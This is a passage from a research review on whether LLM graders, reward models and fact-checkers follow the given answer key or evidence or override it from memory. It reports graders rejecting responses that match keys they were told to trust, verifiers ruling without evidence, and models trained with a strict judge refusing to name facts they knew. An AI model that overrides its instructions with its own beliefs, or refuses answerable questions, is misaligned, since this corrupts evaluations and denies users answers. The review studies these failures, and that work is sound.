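Suppose the original model gives an unsupported answer a log-probability of −20 and a refusal −26, so the answer leads by 6. If training shifts the gap by 4 in favor of the refusal, the reward model still prefers the unsupported answer, but by only 2.

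To look for inherited preferences in reward models that output a number directly, researchers can train different base models on the same pairs. Coman and colleagues did this, though for another purpose. On unanswerable questions, their two reward models built on Qwen 2.5 chose the refusal in 66 and 71 percent of pairs, while the two built on Mistral models chose it in 82 and 83 percent. On answerable questions, all four scored 92 or 93 percent. The base model apparently still affected how readily the reward model accepted a refusal.

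That may not be an inherited preference, as the Mistral models may have learned more from the same data. Training can also introduce a preference that the base model had only weakly or not at all. Llama 3.1 8B chose the correct refusal in 43 percent of pairs when it had to be right in both orders, which is better than chance. A Skywork reward model built on it chose the correct refusal in 8 percent of pairs, where chance is 50 percent.

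If a reward model does prefer answers to refusals, models trained with it will tend to answer when they shouldn't. Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest that training contributes to the errors they found, because it often rewards correct answers and treats a justified "I don't know" as a failure. Some researchers have started to reward faithfulness at each step of a model's reasoning, but this too depends on a reliable judge of faithfulness.

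### Isolating the effect of memory

These results don't show how often a reward model accepts an unsupported claim because it matches what the model learned in training. The unsupported responses in ContextualJudgeBench are mostly invented, so they tend to be false as well. As with the claim that Queen started in Manchester, a judge can reject them either because the text doesn't support them or because they contradict what the judge learned in training.

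A better test would compare unsupported claims that are true, like the one about Freddie Mercury, with unsupported claims that are false but similar in length and style. A judge confined to the text would reject both equally often. If a judge accepted the true claims more often, the difference would measure how much its own knowledge affected its verdicts.

The legal benchmark already has much of the data needed to test whether reward models choose an unsupported answer more often when it's correct. In 347 of its pairs, the text lacks the answer and one response answers anyway. Franzone and colleagues labelled every attempted answer as correct or incorrect by comparing it with the expert's reference answer. They could now divide the 347 pairs by that label and compare how often reward models choose the unsupported answer in each group.

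## Whether graders follow an answer key they disagree with

Marking against a false key looks easier than answering from a false passage, because the grader only has to compare a response with the key, not state the falsehood itself. Lee and colleagues tested whether graders still follow the key when they believe it is wrong. They gave false keys to thirteen models and compared their marking with their marking under the original keys.

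### Two keys and two responses

Each question has an original key, a false key and a response matching each key. The grader judges both responses against both keys, giving four verdicts. For the unfinished sentence "Iceland is made up of a series of ...", the original key is "volcanoes" and the false one is "glaciers."

| Key | Response | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Volcanoes | Volcanoes | Correct |
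| Volcanoes | Glaciers | Incorrect |
| Glaciers | Volcanoes | Incorrect |
| Glaciers | Glaciers | Correct |

Let m be the share of matching responses that the grader accepts under a given key, and n the share of non-matching responses that it rejects. Then

accuracy = (m + n) / 2

and the gap is the accuracy under the original keys minus the accuracy under the false ones. A confined grader would have a gap of zero.

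An accuracy of 50 percent under the false keys is worse than it sounds, because a grader can reach it without ever accepting an answer that matches the key. If it rejects every matching response and grades the rest correctly, then m = 0 and n = 100, and its accuracy is 50 percent.

Lee and colleagues made false keys in two main ways. For a random swap, they used an answer of the same type from another question in the same dataset, replacing a person with a person or a number with a number. In one key, the best goalkeeper at the 2006 World Cup changed from Gianluigi Buffon to Joyce John II, who wasn't a footballer. For a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a mistake that a person might make, such as naming Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper. They kept a plausible swap only if none of the thirteen models accepted it as the right answer.

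The questions came from four datasets: NQ-Open (general knowledge), PopQA (people and things of varying fame), SciQ (science) and FreshQA (which includes facts that change). The graders got OpenAI's SimpleQA prompt, which contains many examples of correct and incorrect answers but no warning that the answer key might contradict the grader's internal knowledge.

### How much accuracy the graders lost

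GPT-4o gave the right verdict 98.5 percent of the time with the original SciQ keys, but only 49.8 percent with random swaps. The table shows how many points some of the graders lost on two of the datasets.

| Grader | NQ-Open, random | NQ-Open, plausible | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 13.0 | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33.4 | 3.5 | 59.8 | 13.2 |
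| Qwen-3-4B | 23.7 | 3.4 | 44.3 | 16.5 |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | 14.6 | 1.9 | 40.0 | 10.4 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 28.9 | 5.8 | 49.3 | 19.1 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 7.2 | 2.1 | 13.8 | 3.5 |

All thirteen graders lost accuracy on random swaps in every dataset. The losses were smallest on PopQA, where GPT-4o lost 27 points. Lee and colleagues point out that most PopQA questions are "who" questions, so replacing one name with another still gives an answer that makes sense. Few of SciQ's answers are names, so a random swap there probably produces more nonsense. Lee and colleagues also suggest that models memorize stable scientific facts especially well.

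They conclude that greater capacity doesn't solve the problem, but their results support this only for size among the models without reasoning. On NQ-Open, for example, the Qwen-2.5 models lost 24, 30 and 24 points at 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters. GPT-5 lost only 2.8 points on the same dataset, and the reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B lost 7.2 where the ordinary version lost 28.9. Size also seems to matter among reasoning models, since the 4-billion-parameter one lost 40 points on SciQ and the larger one lost 14, though this compares only two models. The reasoning versions were also trained differently from the ordinary ones, so reasoning itself may not explain the whole improvement.

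A grader can do poorly with both the original and the swapped keys, so a small gap in accuracy between them doesn't always mean it grades well. Llama 3.1 8B lost only 9 points on SciQ with plausible swaps, but its accuracy with the original keys was already low, at 73 percent, because it often accepted the plausible wrong answer.

### Two ways to disobey a key

Graders with similar totals made different mistakes, as the four verdicts show. These are the shares of correct verdicts on SciQ with random false keys.

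| Grader | Accepted the response that matched the false key | Rejected the original answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.0 | 85.5 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 14.7 | 83.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 47.1 | 23.1 |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | 92.7 | 24.0 |
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 91.8 |

GPT-4o rejected nearly every response. It behaved as if a response had to agree with both the answer key and the model's own memory, which is impossible when the key is false. The reasoning version of Qwen-3-4B usually accepted a response that agreed with either one. Qwen-2.5-72B came closest to grading from memory, and its accuracy of 35 percent was well below what it would have got by rejecting everything.

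These mistakes affect scores differently when a benchmark's key contains errors. A good model will usually give the true answer, and GPT-4o would usually mark that wrong, as the key requires. Its failure to follow the key would show up only when a response repeated the key's mistake. A grader like the small Qwen model would accept both the true answer and the key's answer, so its scores would be higher than the key allows.

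### When the new key matches the grader's belief

To test whether the graders were just bad at handling an altered key, Lee and colleagues ran a control. They took questions on which a grader's own answer differed from the original key, and made the grader's answer the new key. For example, when asked for a word meaning the separation of church and state, GPT-4o had answered "secularism", while the original key was "separationism." On NQ-Open, the gap almost vanished, so the graders could evidently work with a changed key when it matched their own answers.

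The control also suggests that disagreeing with a key isn't enough to make a grader override it. Here the grader disagrees with the original key, but its accuracy was about the same under that key as under the new one. If disagreement always led to overrides, accuracy would have been lower under the original key. The likely reason is that these disagreements were milder. The original keys were real answers to the questions, the grader may have been guessing, and some pairs, like "secularism" and "separationism," are close in meaning. For an override, the grader probably has to disagree confidently, or the key has to look absurd.

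### Famous names and changing facts

Lee and colleagues also replaced names in the keys with those of very famous or very obscure people, ranked by visits to their Wikipedia pages. In one key, Dwayne Johnson replaced John Hurt as the actor who played the Elephant Man in the film. In another, Jeong Ji-u replaced Karpal Singh as the father of Ramkarpal Singh. Every grader had a larger gap with the famous names. A model has a lot of information about Dwayne Johnson, including which films he was in, but may have none about Jeong Ji-u that would rule him out.

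This differs from the earlier finding that models stick to their answers about popular subjects, because here the false answer is the well-known one. The result suggests that a grader's knowledge of the key matters, as well as its knowledge of the question.

On FreshQA, the gap was small for facts that change quickly and larger for facts that never change. The graders may encode changeable facts less firmly, or they may have learned that an unfamiliar answer to such a question could be newer. Graders seem to follow the key most readily when it is most likely to be more up to date than what they learned.

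### What prompting achieved

Lee and colleagues tried four other prompts on GPT-4o. One was a firm instruction to use only the key, with a warning that "the gold target may differ from your own knowledge." Another included worked examples with false keys, such as one naming Joyce John II as best goalkeeper. The last two had the grader reason step by step, either once or several times with a majority vote. The table gives the gap in points.

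| Prompt | NQ-Open, random | NQ-Open, plausible | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37.3 | 13.0 | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Firm instruction | 22.5 | 11.2 | 34.1 | 20.2 |
| Worked examples | 33.3 | 15.6 | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| Step by step | 40.3 | 8.1 | 66.2 | 17.8 |
| Step by step, with vote | 42.7 | 7.1 | 65.4 | 11.8 |

The firm instruction helped a good deal with random swaps but hardly at all with plausible ones. The worked examples made little difference, and they slightly hurt grading with plausible swaps.

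Step-by-step reasoning narrowed the gap for plausible keys and widened it for random ones on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, PopQA, the gap for random keys fell from 27 to 16 points. With reasoning, the gap on SciQ was 66.2 points, so accuracy under the false keys was at most 33.8 percent. Even if GPT-4o had rejected every response matching those keys, it must have failed to reject about a third of the original answers, compared with 14.5 percent under the standard prompt. So reasoning made GPT-4o more likely to grade by its own answer instead of the key.

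Lee and colleagues read 50 of the verdicts with random swaps that were right under the standard prompt but wrong when the model wrote out its reasoning. In all 50, the reasoning relied on the model's own knowledge. One question was about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and the false key was Bing Russell. GPT-4o wrote that the key was incorrect, that the response repeated it and that the right answer was Shere Khan, and then marked the response wrong. Because the sample included only failures, it doesn't show how often reasoning leads a model to override the key.

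Reasoning hurt GPT-4o, but the Qwen models trained to reason did better than the ordinary ones. GPT-4o was following a prompt that asked for at most five short points before the verdict. Training a model to reason at length may also teach it to check its instructions, while asking an ordinary model to explain itself may mostly make it draw on what it knows about the subject. Nobody has tested this explanation on graders directly.

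### Memory or reasonable suspicion

A human marker who saw "Joyce John II" as the answer to a question about goalkeepers would probably suspect that the answers had shifted down a row in a spreadsheet, and it would be a little foolish to follow that key anyway. The graders in this experiment could choose only "correct," "incorrect" or "not attempted." They had no way to report a suspected error, so rejecting the response may have been the closest they could get to objecting.

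The difference between random and plausible swaps supports this reading. Both kinds contradict the grader's memory of the true answer, but "Jens Lehmann" did much less harm than "Joyce John II," so contradicting that memory isn't all that matters. With the less harmful kind of swap, nearly the whole effect disappeared for Llama 3.3 70B on NQ-Open.

But suspicion of absurd keys can't fully explain GPT-4o's rejections, because it still rejected about 40 percent of the responses that matched plausible false keys on SciQ. An answer key with "glaciers" in it isn't absurd, and a grader needs to know something about Iceland to object to it.

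Lee and colleagues reply that a grader that doesn't follow an absurd key has still failed. That is fair for a dataset with deliberately false answers. The results with plausible swaps are a better guide to ordinary grading, because real errors in keys tend to be outdated facts, arithmetic mistakes and misread questions, and rarely replace the correct person with an unrelated one.

### A toothache and fifty verdicts

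Sun and colleagues also noticed, while building their tests of knowledge conflict, that a model graded free-text answers unreliably when the answer key contradicted the model's training. They had planned to use model grading, but switched most of their tasks to multiple choice.

GPT-4o and two people with expertise in language processing labeled 50 answers as correct, partially correct or incorrect. GPT-4o's prompt included instructions to assume the key was right and not to fact-check. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.79 between GPT-4o and the people and 0.90 between the two people.

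That difference may come down to very few answers. If chance agreement were 50 percent, the lower figure would correspond to about 45 matching labels out of 50, and the higher to 47 or 48. Among the disagreements, Sun and colleagues found cases where GPT-4o relied on its own knowledge, but they don't give a count. They had also tried several prompts and kept the one that agreed best with people, so a typical prompt might do worse.

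One example is a question about whether you can treat a toothache at home without seeing a dentist. The answer key is "yes." The passage recommends polishing off the decay with sandpaper and putting motor oil on the tooth, and the response being graded repeated this advice. GPT-4o acknowledged that the response said most tooth pain could be treated at home, but marked it incorrect because the methods were dangerous. Under the rules in the prompt, false details didn't matter as long as the main answer matched the key.

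GPT-4o may well have accepted that people can treat a toothache at home, so this isn't clearly a case of a grader rejecting a key it judged false. It applied its own standard, that harmful advice can't be correct. A firmer reminder to accept the key might not help, because the grader could accept it completely and still mark the response down for the motor oil.

Sun and colleagues warn that newer models may be worse judges, because GPT-5.2 had trouble ignoring its memory in their other tests. But they didn't test GPT-5.2 as a judge, and GPT-5's small losses in the swapped-key experiment are evidence against their concern.

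### Graders in use in 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated the swapped-key experiment on the graders of late 2026. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested GPT-5.6 and Claude models, including Opus 5, on 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. Small and large models gave almost the same marks, and the choice of grader explained only 0.2 percent of the variation in scores. Removing the detailed marking criteria had no measurable effect, but removing the official answer as well made the graders agree less and mark more generously. These graders therefore do use the key, but Lin did not test them with an incorrect one.

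Checks of ordinary grading suggest that overrides are uncommon when keys are mostly right. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) reports a check of 30 verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash that found one error, in which the grader ignored the key and used its own knowledge. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?" and the key was about the cast of the 2003 film, but the response had sensibly taken the question to be about the characters' names. The graders in a study by Feng and colleagues relied on the key too much, if anything. They marked 624 answers against a key and were too strict on 66 and too lenient on five, mostly because the keys were incomplete.

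The wording of the prompt can also lead graders to override the answer key. The SimpleQA prompt is still in use; *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026), for example, uses it with GPT-5 nano as the grader. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) has GPT-5.6 Luna decide whether an answer is "scientifically correct and equivalent to the reference answer." If the reference answer is wrong, no answer can be both, so a grader that rejects every answer, as GPT-4o did, is following its instructions.

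Graders that override the answer key would do the most damage in research that uses false answers on purpose. *Cortex* (2026) uses a model to grade whether edits to another model's stored facts have worked. If an edit contradicts the grader's own memory, overriding the key would make a successful edit look like a failure. Studies of knowledge conflict also use judges to sort responses. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026), the small Llama 3 8B classifies each response as matching the model's memory, the contradicting evidence or neither. In *FutureBench* (2026), two judges with a similar task agreed on 99.4 percent of 6,314 labels, though no person checked the labels and two judges can share a bias. The judges in both studies have an easier task in one respect, because they only identify which answer a response matches and never have to mark a false answer correct.

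### False keys in training

When developers use a grader's verdicts as the reward for training another model, overrides could change what that model learns. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, give a formula for the effect of grading errors:

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

Here ρ⁺ is the share of wrong responses that get a reward, and ρ⁻ is the share of right responses that don't. In theory, J scales the speed of learning. When J is 1, the model learns at full speed; when it is 0, the model learns nothing; and when it is below 0, the model learns the opposite of what the developer wanted.

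If "right" means matching the key, then J is twice the accuracy under the false keys, as a fraction, minus 1. For random swaps on SciQ, J is about 0.91 for GPT-5, almost exactly 0 for GPT-4o, and about −0.30 for Qwen-2.5-72B. A model trained with GPT-4o as the grader would learn nothing from these questions. With Qwen-2.5-72B as the grader, it would learn to give the original answers instead of the ones in the key, which would be a benefit where the key is false by accident.

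This projection is rough because the formula assumes that errors are random among right responses and among wrong ones, while overrides depend on the question. It also applies only to questions with absurd false keys, which are rare in ordinary training data. Following wrong keys also does harm, but the harm may be modest. In one study in the survey, training a model with its own wrong answers as keys lowered its average mathematics score by 1.5 points when 10 percent of the keys were wrong, and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

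Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs, and Yue and Vance (2026) give an example in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*. In 814 training runs, they taught small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know." An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected answer earned 0, and "I don't know" earned 0.5. If the grader wrongly rewarded a single answer, the model mostly memorised it for that question alone.

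Grading errors spread much further when they affect a whole kind of question. Among the 750 training questions, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered twelve about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia. A strict judge with no answer key rejected eleven of those answers. After training, when asked questions it had never trained on, Llama refused to name 98 percent of the 187 former capitals it had known. In a separate test, Yue and Vance changed only the twelve verdicts by hand, and the refusal rate rose from 5 to 90 percent. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know," Llama got 94 percent of the refused capitals right, so it hadn't forgotten them.

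When the judge saw the answer key, the trained models didn't refuse any questions about these capitals. Those keys were correct, so the judge had little reason to override them. But if a grader does override its key, the result suggests checking whether the overrides cluster on one topic. A few scattered overrides would probably have little effect on new questions, while a dozen on one topic might teach a model to avoid that topic or to give the grader's answers.

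### Experiments that would settle it

A grader might override a key because it remembers a different answer or because it suspects the key is broken. To tell these apart, researchers could write questions about invented people and places and give some of them absurd keys. A grader can't remember who won a made-up tournament, so if it rejects a key that lists the winner as "photosynthesis," it must be because the key looks broken. Researchers could compare these results with those for plausible but false keys about facts the grader reliably knows. They could also tell some graders that the key contains deliberate falsehoods, and let others flag a suspicious key while still marking by it. If overrides came from suspicion, either change should remove most of them.

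The same tests should include current models at several levels of reasoning and report all four verdicts separately. It would also be useful to test real mistakes in answer keys. A grader could mark the same responses under the original and corrected keys for the questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* whose answers Zhai and colleagues corrected. To study the effect on training, researchers still need to give a grader false keys for one category of question, use its verdicts as the reward, and see whether the trained model follows the keys or the grader's beliefs on new questions in that category.

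## Whether fact-checkers depend on the evidence in front of them

A verifier has a harder job than a grader with an answer key because it has to find the relevant sentences in a document and decide whether they settle the claim. Researchers showed in 2019 that some verifiers could do well without reading the documents, though memory wasn't the main reason.

### Verdicts without evidence

Schuster and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, to label FEVER claims as supported, refuted or undecided without showing it any evidence. It got 61.7 percent right, compared with 33.3 percent for always giving the same label. BERT was only about eight points behind NSMN, a leading system that did read the evidence.

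To find out why, they counted how often each word pair appeared with each label. In the training data, 83 percent of the claims containing "did not" were labeled "refuted", as were 88 percent of those containing "failed to". A classifier could learn these patterns and use them to label claims without relying on any facts.

Memory might also have helped BERT, because its training data included Wikipedia, the source of FEVER's claims. Schuster and colleagues checked this by testing two versions of a simpler classifier. One started with numerical representations of words learned from a large body of text, which carry some knowledge of the world, and the other started with random ones. The first scored 57.3 percent and the second 54.1, so most of the score came from the wording of the claims.

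The researchers then wrote a test in which a claim's wording couldn't reveal its label. One original item pairs the claim "Tim Roth is an English actor" with a sentence that calls him English. The researchers added a claim and a sentence that both call him American. Pairing each claim with each sentence gives four items, two supported and two refuted. A classifier that sees only the claim has to give it the same label both times, so it gets exactly half of the items right. NSMN's accuracy dropped from 81.8 percent on ordinary FEVER claims to 58.7 percent on this test, and the accuracy of a BERT model with access to the evidence dropped from 86.2 to 58.3 percent. Two people who checked a sample of the test agreed with 94 percent of the labels.

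This design also detects a verifier that relies on memory. A model that has memorized that Roth is English would accept the first claim and reject the second whatever the evidence, so it would also score 50 percent. *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020) describes a later dataset, VitaminC, that uses pairs of similarly worded texts, one supporting a claim and one contradicting it. The review advises developers not to test a fact-checker on FEVER alone.

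Evidence still helped such classifiers a great deal. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, labeled 61.5 percent of FEVER claims correctly from the claims alone and 88.9 percent when also given the evidence.

Today's models can get much further on knowledge alone. Vazhentsev and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate claims from memory and scored it on a scale where guessing gives 50 and 100 is perfect. It got 99.5 on a set of claims about cities and 76.7 on AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims that fact-checking organisations had investigated.

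### Deleting what the verifier cites

Removing evidence is a more direct test. *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (2022) deleted pieces of information from the evidence and compared the models' reactions with people's judgments of whether enough was left. In the newer test by Deng and colleagues, the verifier's own citations determine what to delete:

1. The verifier reads a claim and a numbered list of sentences, with an instruction to rule strictly on the evidence. It returns a label and the numbers of the sentences it relied on.
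2. The researchers delete those sentences and leave the rest of the document alone.
3. The verifier rules on the same claim again, and may cite other sentences.
4. The researchers delete those as well, and continue until they have made four rounds of deletions.

They used only claims that the full document supports or refutes. An ideal verifier would label each claim correctly at first and abstain in every later round.

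Let a₀ be the verifier's accuracy with the full document, and aᵣ the share of claims that still get the original correct label after r deletions. After the first deletion, a high number is a bad sign. The three scores are

immediate sensitivity = 1 − a₁/a₀

end-state retention = 1 − a₄/a₀

ideal offset = 1 − (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄)/4

Each measure is a percentage, and 100 is the best possible result. The name "end-state retention" is confusing because a verifier scores high for retaining little.

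Llama 3.1 8B labeled 83.1 percent of FEVER claims correctly with the full document. Its immediate sensitivity was 43.79, so after one deletion it still gave the original label to 83.1 × (1 − 0.4379), or about 46.7 percent of claims. The other accuracies after deletion in this table are calculated the same way.

| Verifier | Full document | After one deletion | After four deletions | Immediate sensitivity | End-state retention | Ideal offset |
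|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1 | 46.7 | 26.7 | 43.8 | 67.9 | 62.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2 | 39.3 | 19.0 | 54.9 | 78.2 | 71.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.9 | 32.8 | 13.5 | 60.0 | 83.5 | 77.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 83.2 | 27.5 | 3.8 | 67.0 | 95.5 | 85.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8 | 20.1 | 1.3 | 75.2 | 98.3 | 90.7 |

A verifier could also lose accuracy by switching from "supported" to "refuted" instead of abstaining, but this rarely happened. The highest rate for any model on any dataset was about 3 percent. All of these models are now old, and most are small.

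### Memory or leftover evidence?

Deng and colleagues conclude that untrained verifiers rely more on their parametric knowledge than on the evidence. Their scores don't support a conclusion that strong, because the first deletion removes only the sentences a verifier cited, which often leaves good evidence behind. These verifiers cited 65 to 70 percent of the sentences that FEVER's annotators had marked as evidence, so about a third of those sentences were still in the documents for the second ruling. The annotators marked enough sentences to settle each claim but not necessarily every relevant one, so other evidence may have remained too. A verifier that kept its verdict may therefore have based it on the evidence that was left.

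The later rounds help show whether the models relied on memory or on evidence left in the text. Deleting more sentences removes support from the text, but a model can still use a fact it remembers. Gemini kept the original label on 20 percent of claims after one deletion and on 1.3 percent after four. If memory had produced those 20 percent, most of them should have survived the later deletions. Qwen2.5-32B shows the same pattern. For these two models, leftover evidence probably explains most of the first-round result, along with irrelevant sentences that they mistook for evidence. This isn't certain, because a model might draw on memory only while there is still a plausible sentence to cite.

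After four rounds, Llama still gave the original label to 27 percent of claims and GPT-4o-mini to 19 percent. Memory is the most likely explanation for a good part of that, but even these two models had lost more than two-thirds of their original accuracy by then.

On SciFact, a set of scientific claims with research abstracts as evidence, Llama's immediate sensitivity was 47.7, about the same as on FEVER. But its end-state retention was 93.3, compared with 67.9 on FEVER, and the other four untrained models scored above 97. Models presumably remember less about individual research papers than about the subjects of Wikipedia pages, so this fits the idea that what Llama retained on FEVER came from memory. But abstracts are short, so four deletions may also leave almost nothing to cite.

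Deng and colleagues also looked inside the model for signs that it was relying on memory. They recorded Llama's internal activity just before it answered, both with a document and with no document and an instruction to use general knowledge. As they deleted evidence, its activity shifted towards the no-document state. Some of this shift would happen whatever the verdict was based on, because a document with fewer sentences is more like no document. But the same kind of deletions shifted activity much less, on three of the four datasets, in a version of Llama they had trained to abstain after deletions. This suggests that shorter documents don't explain the whole shift, although the trained version also gave different verdicts, which could account for the difference.

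A cleaner test takes away all the relevant evidence at once. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues did this with 300 AVeriTeC claims in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026). They first gave their judges the annotators' evidence mixed with passages written for other claims, and then only the passages for other claims. Without any relevant evidence, a judge with 9 billion parameters still ruled on 43 claims, and one with 27 billion ruled on 21. The judges mostly repeated the verdicts they had given with the evidence.

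These rates of 14 and 7 percent are much lower than Llama's after one deletion, which again suggests that leftover evidence inflated the first-round figures. But the models were different, and real-world claims are harder to judge from memory than FEVER's, which could also explain the gap. Pavlíček and colleagues don't treat the 43 and 21 verdicts as straightforward errors, because a model may have remembered the right answer, but they are errors for a judge strictly confined to the evidence it is given.

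### The price of abstaining

A verifier can do well on a removal test by abstaining too much. One that always abstained would score a perfect 100 for ideal offset. The larger of the two judges made half as many rulings without evidence as the smaller one, but with the evidence it was right on only 156 claims, compared with 186, because it abstained far more often and was no more accurate when it did rule.

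In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, the same team (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) used a fact-checking system built on a 9-billion-parameter model to check 293 claims. The system wrongly answered "not enough information" on 34 claims that the evidence settles. In 33 of these cases, the judge had the complete evidence.

The judge itself abstained on 15 of the 33. On the other 18, it gave a verdict, but a program overruled it. The program's rules enforced a kind of confinement to the evidence. For example, it accepted "supported" or "refuted" only if the judge had also marked at least one passage as pointing that way, with a confidence of 0.6 or more. These rules lowered accuracy on AVeriTeC by six points, to 65 percent.

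One claim was that Labor Day is "incapable of" honouring what workers have contributed to the country. The judge found the sentence stating that the holiday does honour this and reasoned that the claim was refuted, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. The program found no passage marked as supporting the claim, so it changed the verdict to "not enough information." The rule stopped a false verdict, but it also hid that the judge had read the evidence correctly.

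### Credit for keeping a correct belief

A verifier fails the removal test if it keeps its verdict without support from the text. Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) sometimes count this behavior as a success in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*. (This Sun is not the lead author of *Task Matters*.) They think a verifier that is right from memory should keep its verdict when shown false evidence.

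The first step is to ask the verifier about a claim several times with no evidence. Its belief is classed as confident if it gives the same verdict every time, and uncertain otherwise. The belief is also classed as right or wrong, which gives four possible states.

The verifier then sees evidence that goes against its belief. If the belief is right, the evidence is false. GPT-4o produced it, either by replacing names, dates and other details in real evidence or by writing a convincing passage for the wrong verdict. If the belief is wrong, the evidence is genuine. The persistence rate is the share of right beliefs that survive false evidence, and the correction rate is the share of wrong beliefs that genuine evidence corrects. Then

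margin = persistence rate + correction rate − 1

A verifier that accepted all evidence would have a correction rate of 1, a persistence rate of 0 and a margin of zero. The margin would also be zero for a verifier that ignored all evidence or tossed a coin. A positive margin means that genuine evidence changes the verifier's verdict more often than false evidence does.

Each published margin is the sum of the figure for confident beliefs and the figure for uncertain ones, so it can range from −2 to 2. For DeepSeek-V3, the sum is 0.125 + 0.110 = 0.235. Uncertain beliefs contribute almost half of that total, although they cover only 7 percent of the model's claims. The first two columns of figures in this table give percentages for confident beliefs.

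| Verifier | Persistence rate | Correction rate | Published margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.7 | 40.8 | +0.235 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.3 | 43.7 | +0.085 |
| Phi-4 | 49.4 | 42.8 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.6 | 29.8 | −0.115 |
| Mistral-7B | 71.6 | 26.4 | −0.190 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 24.7 | −0.521 |
| Llama3-8B | 30.0 | 30.8 | −0.661 |

False evidence led Llama3-8B to abandon 70 percent of its confident correct beliefs, while genuine evidence corrected only 31 percent of its confident wrong ones. The quality of the writing may partly explain this surprising gap. GPT-4o had instructions to write convincing content for one side, whereas the genuine evidence often consists of scraps of web text. The genuine evidence on a claim about the national debt, for example, runs together dates and half-sentences about Obama, Trump, Bush and Reagan. The passages that GPT-4o wrote from scratch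 also misled most models more than the altered details did, much as Xie and colleagues had found with question answering.

Human reviewers also found that 12 of 100 examples of the false evidence didn't clearly point to the wrong verdict. A verifier could keep its verdict on those just by reading carefully.

The results still suggest that some models are better than others at telling good evidence from bad, and that size helps. Within the Llama 3 family, the margin was negative for the 1- and 3-billion-parameter models and reached 0.50 for the 70-billion-parameter model. Current models may do better still.

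These results don't measure how well a verifier follows an instruction to stay within the evidence. The prompt called for a verdict based on "the provided information and your internal knowledge," so a verifier that kept its belief was following instructions. The only permitted answers were "support" and "refute," with no option to abstain.

### When following the evidence would win

Even DeepSeek-V3, which had the best margin of the seven, would often do better by simply following the evidence. The earlier formula for when overriding pays shows this. As before, d is the share of disagreements in which the evidence is right. When DeepSeek-V3 has a confident belief that conflicts with the evidence,

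accuracy = 0.4075d + 0.717(1 − d)

If the evidence is right in a share d of the disagreements, a verifier that always follows it has an accuracy of d on them. That equals DeepSeek-V3's accuracy when d = 0.717/1.3095, or about 0.55, and above that point always following the evidence is more accurate. At d = 0.9, DeepSeek-V3 would be right in only 44 percent of the disagreements, compared with 90 percent for a verifier that always follows the evidence.

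A verifier that always ignored the evidence would have an accuracy of 1 − d, which is higher than DeepSeek-V3's when d is below about 0.41. DeepSeek-V3 therefore beats both fixed rules, always following the evidence and always ignoring it, only when the evidence is right in about 41 to 55 percent of the disagreements. If a model's persistence and correction add up to less than 1, as they do for the bottom five models in the table, then for every value of d, at least one of the fixed rules is more accurate than the model.

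These figures put DeepSeek-V3 at a slight disadvantage, because they assume that the verifier following the evidence never misreads it. Some of the genuine evidence was hard to read, so the true break-even point is probably somewhat above 55 percent.

Sun and colleagues also tested the verifiers on news events from 2024 and 2025 that happened after the models' training had ended. They kept the claims that the models got wrong without evidence, then supplied accurate evidence. DeepSeek-V3 was still wrong on 43 percent of these claims and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 74 percent. Llama3-8B, which had the worst margin, was wrong on only 3 percent. All the claims were true, so a model that accepts any claim with a text attached would do very well on this test. But DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini often rejected the evidence even though they had no knowledge of the events that could contradict it.

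### Letting stability decide

Sun and colleagues propose a method for choosing between belief and evidence that needs no further training. The verifier judges the claim several times from memory and several times with the evidence, and each time the system records p, the probability it gives to "true". The system then measures how much those probabilities vary:

instability = H(average of p) − average of H(p)

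The entropy of a yes-or-no answer is H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when it is evenly split. The instability, known as the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is 0 if every run gives the same probability and 1 if half the runs are certain the claim is true and the other half are certain it's false.

The system uses the verdict with evidence unless the evidence makes the answers clearly less stable. To check this, it subtracts the instability with evidence from the instability without it. If the result is at or below a small negative threshold, between −0.08 and −0.06, it keeps the verdict from memory.

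One example uses a claim about how often arrested high-school students fail to graduate. Ten runs from memory gave almost identical probabilities, with an instability of 0.001. With a muddled false passage added, the probabilities ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, and the instability rose to 0.224. Subtracting the second instability from the first gives about −0.22, so the system kept its original verdict, which was right.

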